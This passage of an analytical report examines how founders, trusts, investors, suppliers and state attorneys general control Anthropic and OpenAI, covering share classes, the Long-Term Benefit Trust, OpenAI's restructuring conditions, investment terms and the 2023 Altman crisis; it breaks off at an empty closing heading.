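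The first part of the design is the public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that the law requires a progress report every two years but no independent audit, and that only shareholders can sue if the board neglects the purpose. Anthropic has told investors that its directors are safe from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. The duty therefore gives legal protection to directors who choose caution but does little to make them choose it. OpenAI's 2025 charter is stricter on safety and security issues, where directors may consider only the mission.

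The second part of Anthropic's structure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds its own class of stock with the right to elect directors. Under the charter of May 2024, preferred stockholders elected one of Anthropic's five directors and common stockholders another. The trust would elect the other three by May 2027 at the latest, or sooner if Anthropic raised $6 billion. Early investors kept a board seat, but the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board.

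The October 2026 prospectus added more layers. Anthropic describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holder | General shareholder votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and most other shareholders | One vote a share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
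| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None, but votes on certain limited matters | No |

Class A is the stock that Anthropic sold to the public. Amazon and Google hold their combined 28% in Class N stock, which they can't vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that Class N stock turns into Class A when its owner sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so a pension fund that bought Amazon's shares could vote them. This would reduce the voting power of other Class A holders, since the class as a whole never gets more than 49.9% of the vote. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund also holds 846.8 million Class N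 shares, roughly 5% of the company.

The single Class T share never expires. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees don't manage the company or set its strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust can't fire the chief executive directly. It could, however, replace its directors with people who would vote to do so.

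Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on its nominating committee. A separate committee on safety and risk consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

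According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders held no extra votes before the listing, and the Class F share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Its voting weight adjusts so that issuing more Class A stock can't reduce it below 50.1%. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that each founder has one vote inside the company that holds the share, and that a majority normally decides, though a few decisions need more. Four of the seven founders can therefore settle most questions put to shareholders, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot do so alone.

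Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company, which would reduce their stake from 10% to about 2% and leave the 50.1% unchanged.

### What a 2% holder can decide

An outside fund that owns 2% of the Class A stock has about 1% of the general vote, because Class A carries 49.9% of that vote. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering* confirm this method, because each founder personally owns about 3.2% of Class A, which comes to 1.6% of all votes. A fund with 2% of the whole company, held entirely in Class A, would cast about 1.5% of the general vote. At least a third of the stock has no vote, so the fund would own at least 3% of Class A.

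Neither figure decides a vote while the founders agree. Even if every other Class A holder voted against them, they would win with 50.1% of the vote, plus about 11% from their own Class A shares. Anthropic warns buyers that they generally won't affect the outcome of a vote, "regardless of how they vote".

The fund would have its best chance of deciding a vote if the founders deadlocked. When they can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split in the Class A vote, provided enough holders take part. There are seven founders, so a deadlock requires an abstention or a vacancy. Even then, the fund's 2% would decide the matter only in a very close contest, for example if the other Class A votes divided 49.5% to 48.5%.

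The fund has no more say over the board. The trust and the founders can together elect every director (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). One venture investor, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, still has a seat, although press estimates put Spark's stake at around half a percent. Razavi, who championed Anthropic in 2023, hears things in the boardroom that a passive holder of 2% won't, but neither Spark nor any other venture firm has the votes to keep her there.

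The fund could sue, but so could much smaller investors. Delaware lets shareholders sue over the public benefit if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it, and they can form a group to reach either threshold. This fund's 2% stake in a $1.5 trillion company would be worth $30 billion, 15,000 times the $2 million threshold. Courts also give directors wide discretion over how to balance the competing interests, so such a suit is hard for any investor to win.

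If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it and the founders lose their majority. Class A holders would then decide general questions and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The fund would have 2% of that vote, and the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. On a board of nine with five trust seats, Class A holders would fill one or two seats a year. They could not win a majority of the board unless the trust first lost its power.

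### Two accounts of how guardians fail

Both designs depend on mission guardians, people who can put the company's mission ahead of investors' profit. Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, fear that guardians may do too much with that power. The Harvard Law Review chapter predicts that they will do too little. The two arguments start from the same design and part company at the second step:

| Step | Fried and Reiter | *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* |
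| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The design | Investors supply the money, but people they did not choose decide how much profit to give up. | Founders shield the board from shareholders so that it will act more responsibly. |
| 2. The weak point | The mission is open-ended, so no pay scheme can reward guardians for serving it, and nobody can replace them if they serve it badly. | Employees and suppliers also hold equity, and the company cannot do without them. |
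| 3. Under strain | Guardians push ahead with their own reading of the mission. | Employees or suppliers threaten to leave, and the guardians give way. |
| 4. The result | Investors lose money and the mission suffers as well. | The company drifts towards profit. |
| 5. The remedy | Let a supermajority of investors remove the guardians. | Deal with everyone paid in equity, not only shareholders. |

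Fried and Reiter rest much of their case on the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to an eleven-seat board, with two seats for its own appointees and nine for independent directors who would choose one another. Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could override Unilever on both. For two decades any conflicts stayed private. The directors say the arrangement sometimes worked. When the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, they objected and Unilever dropped the idea.

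In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Its directors thought sales in the occupied territories were inconsistent with the company's values. Lawsuits and counter-boycotts followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. During the dispute Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt the investors and also made the sales they opposed harder to end.

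The case illustrates the second step of Fried and Reiter's argument. The agreement listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows. Fried and Reiter contend that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside these priorities, but nobody could dismiss directors who disagreed. Anthropic's purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", is much vaguer than opposition to a hormone, and trustees could honestly read it as a reason to slow down or to race ahead of a less careful rival.

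The case is weaker as evidence that guardians do too much. The directors lost because Unilever still ran the business and found a way around them. The other failure in the paper, at OpenAI, ended similarly. Fried and Reiter think the directors who dismissed Altman acted at least partly for the sake of safety, and nearly all of them lost their seats when he returned. In both cases the guardians had a formal right, but the other side had more practical power. This could mean that guardians should never have such rights, or that these guardians' rights were too weak to withstand a fight.

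Fried and Reiter could find only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, with guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with investors' interests from the beginning, and three cases are too few to settle much. They don't claim that such guardians always fail, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's. The timing of Unilever's losses doesn't establish how much of them the boycott caused. Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he describes.

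The drift argument began with listed companies. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales imagined a buyer who offers a high price for a company that doesn't pollute because he plans to make it pollute. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision hardly affects the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who foresee this start polluting first to avoid the takeover. Hart and Zingales therefore suggested giving less power to shareholders and more to boards or controlling owners.

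Anthropic has largely protected itself from a hostile takeover. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's warning that its structure makes an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder. A Delaware judge also ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation need not seek the highest reasonable price when it is for sale. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this protection doesn't help enough, because frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers and a few suppliers of computing power, whom they pay or court with equity. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They can threaten to leave or withhold what the company needs, and, like shareholders, they gain when profits rise.

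The chapter's evidence comes mainly from OpenAI, where employees threatened to leave for Microsoft in 2023 after the board dismissed Altman, and the board gave in. This shows that employees can defeat guardians, but not that equity motivated them, since they may also have trusted Altman or thought the dismissal careless. The account still fits Anthropic, which depends on Amazon and Google, suppliers whose leverage doesn't rest on votes.

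The chapter also identifies a weakness in the trust itself. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue a trustee for failing them, but this one exists to serve a purpose and has no such beneficiaries. Under the original design, the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce its terms in court. They might sue trustees who damaged the business, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed an unsafe but profitable product.

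### Who can overrule the trust

Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic had reduced the danger to its investors with a clause they call a "kill switch" and Anthropic calls a "failsafe". Under its earlier charter, a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule, change or abolish the trust. Investors who believed the trustees were wrecking the company could, in principle, remove them. The same clause made the trustees weaker guardians, because they knew a costly decision might end their power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

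Public information about the size of the required majority is poor. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a set of machine-written checks on the old charter, describes two routes. One required 75% of the voting power at first and 85% later. The other required majorities of the founders' and the preferred investors' stock. Non-voting stock was not counted, which would have excluded the big strategic holders. The checks are unreliable on dates, and the thresholds may also be wrong.

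If these figures are roughly right, investors could never have removed the guardians without the founders' help. Just before the listing, each of the seven founders owned at least 3.6% of the Class A stock, or about a quarter in total. That left all other Class A holders with about 75%, well short of the 85% needed for the first route. The second route required the founders by definition.

The listing documents give the founders a larger role. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is consistent with the voting rights of the other classes. Amendments to the Class T stock have their own conditions, separate from ordinary shareholder votes, so the founders' 50.1% is not enough. The employees' Class E stock votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI calls "specified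 protections". Outside investors can't reach a majority of the general vote without the founders, who on Mowshowitz's reading don't need the investors to overrule the trust.

Anthropic has also provided for the Class T stock to be eliminated, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

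The employees' vote could protect the trust or weaken it. A founder who wanted to get rid of an inconvenient trust would also have to win over staff, many of whom may have joined because of the company's stance on safety. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* expects employees to push a company towards profit, and they would be voting after their other stock had made many of them rich. A delay to a very profitable model would test their loyalty to the trust more than anything that has happened so far.

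Investors accepted this arrangement with little objection. Fried and Reiter had predicted in May 2026 that few firms would choose guardians whom investors couldn't remove, since the risk to investors was now clear. Six months later the public bought stock in a company whose investors can't remove the guardians on their own, and the shares closed their first day 17% above the offering price. The buyers may have trusted the founders to protect the business from the trustees, or not considered the trustees at all.

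### Are founders more careful than investors?

The case for giving founders this much power is that they care about the mission and shareholders mostly don't. In an early version of the filing, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Anthropic describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests in the short or long term. Investors can't vote such decisions down, so the structure at least lets the founders be cautious when caution costs shareholders money.

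This structure doesn't make caution likely unless the people in charge want it. If the directors chosen by the trust vote to hold a new model back for six months and most of the founders want to release it, the founders can't use the Class F share to remove those directors. They can argue for release, and they can overrule the trust if they also persuade the employees. If the founders want to wait and the trust's directors want to release, the directors could replace the chief executive, and the founders would again have to turn to the employees. In both cases, the trust's directors, the founders and the employees decide when to release the model, and outside shareholders have no formal part in the decision.

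Some of what the founders want is on record. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads the filing to mean that the business will lose to rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve their successors. Shareholders didn't impose this strategy through their votes. Competition was much of the reason for it, and a special class of stock can't protect a board from competitors. Fried and Reiter argue that if one or two companies with guardians pass up a profitable opportunity for the sake of their mission, companies without guardians will take it.

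The founders also have a financial interest. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, their 10% is worth about $150 billion. After giving away the 80% they have pledged, they would still have about $30 billion, or more than $4 billion each, and the causes they support would receive more if the share price rose. Someone who plans to spend the money on curing diseases may want the price to rise as much as a hedge fund does. The pledge still weakens the founders' personal motive, and it is a better reason to trust them than their 50.1% is.

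Founder control has not reliably made companies elsewhere more cautious. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 as having more than one class of stock, so the arrangement is nearly the norm among companies with no special concern for safety. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The Straits Times reports that Meta had for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise those issues at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted the company to take more care but lacked the votes to make it do so.

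Anthropic has more checks than Meta. Seven people share the controlling vote, the trust picks most of the directors, and the law requires the board to weigh the interests of outsiders. Fried and Reiter observe that, by May 2026, the company had avoided anything like the breakdowns at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Its structure protects safety best while the founders' judgement is good, and it depends more on the trust as they leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have gone, and he sees the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. The current trustees' careers have been in global health, national security, central banking and physics. The company says its trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other things.

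## Conditions attached to money, and the restructuring of OpenAI

An investor that can't win a shareholder vote can still attach conditions to its money. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but only $20 billion if OpenAI kept its existing way of dividing profits. OpenAI changed it, though its managers had already wanted to, and two state governments rewrote other parts of the restructuring plan before it went through.

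### How money steers without a vote

The simplest way to attach conditions to an investment is to pay in instalments. An investor might promise a developer $10 billion for a data centre, pay $4 billion up front and withhold the rest until the company signs 50 large customers. The developer starts building, counting on the full $10 billion, so its managers will pursue those customers even if the board never mentions them.

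The investor has less leverage than it appears to, because withholding $6 billion after a missed target could ruin a business in which it has already invested $4 billion. The investor might pay anyway, and managers who expect that may feel less pressure to meet the target. A contract can reduce this problem by setting in advance a smaller second payment for a missed target, so the investor doesn't have to decide at that point whether to withhold the money.

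Convertible debt is a loan that converts into shares on agreed terms. When those terms require a change to the company, such as ending a limit on investors' profits, the company has to make the change or remain in debt. A developer that has already spent a $1 billion loan on chips can't easily repay it.

Strategic investors can also use their position as suppliers. A cloud company can ask for exclusivity, so that the developer buys computing from nobody else and cannot switch quickly if the two fall out. It can also recover much of its investment as sales. Suppose it buys $4 billion of a developer's stock, and the developer promises to spend $4 billion on its cloud. If that service costs $2.5 billion to provide, the stock has cost the cloud company $2.5 billion. Meanwhile, the developer has built its software around one supplier's machines.

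### OpenAI's plan and SoftBank's condition

In 2024 a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's business under a capped-profit structure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October in response to news that OpenAI planned to turn the nonprofit into a for-profit public benefit corporation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business.

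OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. According to press reports, investors received convertible notes that would become ordinary shares only if OpenAI restructured and lifted the cap on profits. If it didn't do so within two years, they could reportedly ask for their money back or renegotiate the price. OpenAI didn't publish these terms, so they are weaker evidence of investor influence than the terms SoftBank announced the following spring.

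SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out an investment in two payments, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December. The December payment would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026. The waterfall is the order in which a company's profits flow to its owners. SoftBank took convertible rights instead of shares, and these could become preferred stock in a new company once OpenAI met the condition.

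SoftBank's published condition concerned only the division of profits. Its announcement included nothing about who should choose OpenAI's directors, though the full contract may have contained other conditions. SoftBank said it was investing because it wanted to bring about "Artificial Super Intelligence" and considered OpenAI the company closest to artificial general intelligence, a step toward that goal.

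### What the attorneys general changed

Delaware and California could obstruct the plan because OpenAI was a charity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. Neither attorney general needed a law about AI, but they could not have used the same power over Anthropic, which was never a charity.

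In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent in May, dismissed the petition as resting on "serious misconceptions". That same month OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control and said it would instead create a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit.

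The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. This account is believable, even if the two attorneys general were not the only cause. Before going ahead, OpenAI wanted a statement that they would not object, and they were negotiating with it over that statement. Their review had also been open for seven months before the plan changed. However, elected officials have an incentive to claim credit, and OpenAI was also facing the petitioners and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, an early donor.

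Negotiations went on until October 2025, when both states agreed not to object, on conditions. The memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI is the fuller record. The main terms were these:

- **Control:** The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the new company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N. (Anthropic uses the same name for its non-voting shares.) The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new stock that votes on directors, apart from some stock issued in acquisitions.
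- **Safety decisions:** The new company's charter must confine its directors to the mission on safety and security.
- **Stopping a release:** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
- **Resources:** The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge.
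- **Oversight:** The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to weaker rights for its own stock. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Some of these conditions were new, and others protected what already existed. The committee had power over releases before the restructuring, under a September 2024 decision by the nonprofit's board, and the memorandum describes the arrangement as continuing current practice. The states kept the committee out of the new company, where it would have been closer to investors' money. They also obtained a charter rule on safety decisions that stockholders can't easily undo.

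The conditions leave gaps in the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit's board can give up its Class N stock, and with it that control, as long as it sends notice. The states asked for only two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board, so most may serve on both. Both states call the nonprofit's power to appoint company directors "sole" but don't use that word for its power to remove them, so other stockholders may be able to remove them too. Experts told CalMatters, in an article San Jose Inside republished as *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, that the nonprofit's control was nominal and that there were numerous ways the for-profit company could end up in charge.

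In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had criticised the original plan, counted 20 concessions. It judged the outcome still contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. This judgement carries some weight because the campaign had no reason to flatter OpenAI.

### What Microsoft gave up and kept

Microsoft had more to lose from a restructuring than any other investor. It had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. According to GeekWire, it also had the first right to supply any further computing, and OpenAI couldn't develop products jointly with other companies. OpenAI could hardly have replaced Microsoft's capped share of the profits without Microsoft's agreement.

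Microsoft's replacement was a 27% stake in ordinary stock. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until someone verifies that artificial general intelligence exists or 2030, whichever comes first, but lost its claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply computing and let OpenAI work with others. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

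In February 2026 Microsoft was still the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's simpler programming interfaces, in which a customer's software sends a request, gets an answer and disconnects. Fortune therefore overstates the change by calling it the end of Microsoft's cloud exclusivity. Microsoft also still received a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from deals with rival clouds.

### Who changed what

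| Part of the restructuring | Who wanted it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending capped profits | Management planned it, and SoftBank made $20 billion depend on it | Ordinary stock replaced the capped interests |
| Removing the nonprofit from control | OpenAI's first proposal | Dropped after pressure from both states |
| Mission-only rule on safety decisions | Both states | In the new company's charter |
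| Safety committee kept in the nonprofit | Both states | Committee can still halt a release |
| Freedom to use other clouds | OpenAI, by the look of the deal | Microsoft gave ground for $250 billion in sales |

SoftBank had leverage and pressed for a specific change by a specific date, but it is harder to say whether it caused that change. The plan was in the news about six months before SoftBank set its condition, so SoftBank can't have thought of it first. The earlier investors may have done more to bring it about, but their reported terms appeared at about the same time as the plan and could just as easily have been management's idea.

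SoftBank's deadline may have mattered more than its demand that OpenAI restructure. OpenAI finished restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before the year-end deadline, after long negotiations in which either side might otherwise have waited. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that the money arrived on 26 December and took SoftBank's stake to about 11%, with co-investors supplying the rest of the $40 billion. The condition could also have helped OpenAI's managers with the attorneys general, who would have known that blocking the deal would cost the company $20 billion. Managers sometimes welcome an investor's ultimatum for this reason, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI's managers did.

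SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit stayed in control. Either investors had never cared much about ending that control or they conceded the point. Their published demand concerned profits, and the states' demands mostly concerned control and safety, so OpenAI could satisfy both. The case therefore doesn't show whether investors or states would prevail if investors set a condition that the states forbade OpenAI to meet.

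### What cloud companies ask for

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information on their partnerships. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes what strategic investors obtain from developers, drawing on internal documents supplied up to September 2024. The staff removed many names and details to protect trade secrets, so it is often impossible to tell which partnership a finding concerns. They made no judgement on whether anyone had broken the law.

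At least one deal let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. The staff add that investors had used these rights to different extents, and that the rights varied in how much they could affect the developer's daily work. Microsoft also held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and Reid Hoffman served on both companies' boards for more than three years. These arrangements let investors make their views heard, but they don't establish that a developer ever changed its plans as a result.

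The spending commitments are easier to measure:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported cloud spending promised in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before counting any tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Google's partner had therefore promised to spend more on Google's cloud than Google had invested. One cloud company claimed publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but the staff found internal documents suggesting that several companies saw them as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment as the first strategic reason for its partnership. Another noted that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if the developer ran out of money. An investor in that position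 can be demanding because it would lose less from a quarrel with the developer than a venture fund would.

The investors also gained information from the developers. One saw a developer's weekly revenue figures, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A developer has less bargaining power when its investor can carry on without it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI vanished, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

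At least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it couldn't launch a new model on its own service first. The reason for this condition on releases was commercial, and it could reduce safety. A developer worried about misuse might want to release a model first to its own customers, whom it can watch more closely, and a parity clause without an exception would hinder that.

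### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's 2026 investment in OpenAI combined several of these methods. Amazon paid $15 billion first and promised $35 billion more, which OpenAI said would follow "when certain conditions are met". The promise is in Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter it filed with the markets regulator on 27 February with many terms blacked out.

Under the letter, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time. It had to buy them all if OpenAI prepared a stock-market listing or reached a milestone that the two companies kept secret. The promise would lapse if their cloud collaboration agreement ended, or at the end of 2028. OpenAI also had to be solvent, have the necessary regulatory approvals, and not have agreed to sell itself. Amazon blacked out the conditions concerning its commercial agreements with OpenAI.

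The secret milestone drew much speculation. The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, published before the signing, that the money would depend on a listing or on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). After the signing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which doesn't quite rule out a payment that starts when AGI is reached.

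Amazon paid early. It sent $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion by the start of August, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a later Amazon filing. A listing would have obliged Amazon to buy only after a public filing, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI's June filing was confidential. The secret milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the shares within days, unless the law allowed it to buy only some. The split payment suggests that Amazon chose to make at least the first part, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had reached any milestone.

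The clearest pressure in the letter was to use Amazon's own products. OpenAI would have lost the $35 billion if it had left the cloud collaboration before Amazon paid. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion over eight years, twice what Amazon invested, and agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Once Amazon had paid, the instalments gave it no further hold over OpenAI, but the cloud contract still ties the companies together.

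SoftBank attached far fewer conditions to its 2026 investment. Its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced another $30 billion, subject to customary closing conditions, and its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) describes payment in $10 billion instalments on fixed dates. SoftBank borrowed the money for the July instalment. Such instalments help an investor spread out its own fundraising but give it little say over what the company does between payments.

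### No safety condition on record

None of the financing terms made public in these deals requires a safety practice. SoftBank's conditions concern profits and closing formalities. The readable conditions in Amazon's letter concern money, regulatory approval and the state of the company. The FTC staff's list of key terms covers equity, consultation, exclusivity, cloud spending and shared resources, but not testing a model before release. The closest thing to a safety term is a spokesperson's promise, made when Microsoft left OpenAI's board, to hold regular meetings with stakeholders to strengthen collaboration on safety and security, but no money depended on those meetings.

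The absence of safety conditions from the published terms is only limited evidence that none exist. Amazon's letter provides for a "Specified Event" that could suspend its duty to pay, but the definition is blacked out. The event could be a serious accident or a contract dispute. The published document also omits the main purchase agreement and a separate investment letter. Still, a company that had won a safety condition would have some reason to advertise it, and Amazon, SoftBank and Microsoft all publicised the other benefits of their deals.

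An investor could impose a safety condition by withholding an instalment until an outside laboratory had tested a model, as SoftBank withheld one until OpenAI had changed its profit rules. Only the two companies can enforce the terms of Amazon's letter, so if it contains a hidden safety condition, Amazon could waive it without telling the public. In OpenAI's case, the explicit safety conditions came from two attorneys general, not from investors.

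### When the threat to withhold money fails

A developer with enough money of its own can ignore an investor's conditions. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, about $131.7 billion in total, before it had sold any stock to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) adds that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Its cash and investments would cover more than seven years of spending at that rate, though the rate had nearly quadrupled in twelve months. Anthropic therefore didn't need the money that a fund could threaten to withhold from its next round.

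OpenAI is more exposed because it still depends on private investors. Its losses deepened in the same quarter, and it has put off its listing until next year. But it has had many investors to choose from, and one fund's refusal matters less when Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank are all investing.

Suppliers keep their influence for longer. Anthropic's $131.7 billion is far less than the $231 billion it has committed to spend with Google and Amazon, and its cash doesn't help if nobody has chips to sell. If either company wanted to influence how Anthropic trains or releases a model, the main threat would be to delay a data centre, which it could do without owning shares.

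## Investor pressure in two crises: OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it kept refusing after the government blacklisted it. Both decisions alarmed investors, some of whom tried to influence what happened next. OpenAI's investors got the outcome they wanted, though its staff probably did more to bring it about. Several of Anthropic's larger investors reportedly wanted a settlement with the Pentagon, but the two sides had not reached one by late November 2026.

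### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to remove Altman, which they could do without any investor's consent. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

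No investor could vote to reverse Altman's dismissal, so they tried other means. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was an early backer, wrote on X the next day that he wanted Altman back at OpenAI and would support him in whatever he did next. Thrive Capital, another venture firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and staff would lose that payout if the company fell apart. According to press reports citing unnamed people, Thrive and other investors urged Microsoft to help restore Altman, and some investors asked lawyers whether they could sue the directors. The investors would have had a poor case because the directors ran a charity.

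Talks about Altman's return broke down on the Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

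In a deposition for a later lawsuit, Sutskever testified that over that weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The directors evidently felt free to consider such a merger, but they couldn't make employees stay at OpenAI.

### Nadella's denial and Musk's lost suit

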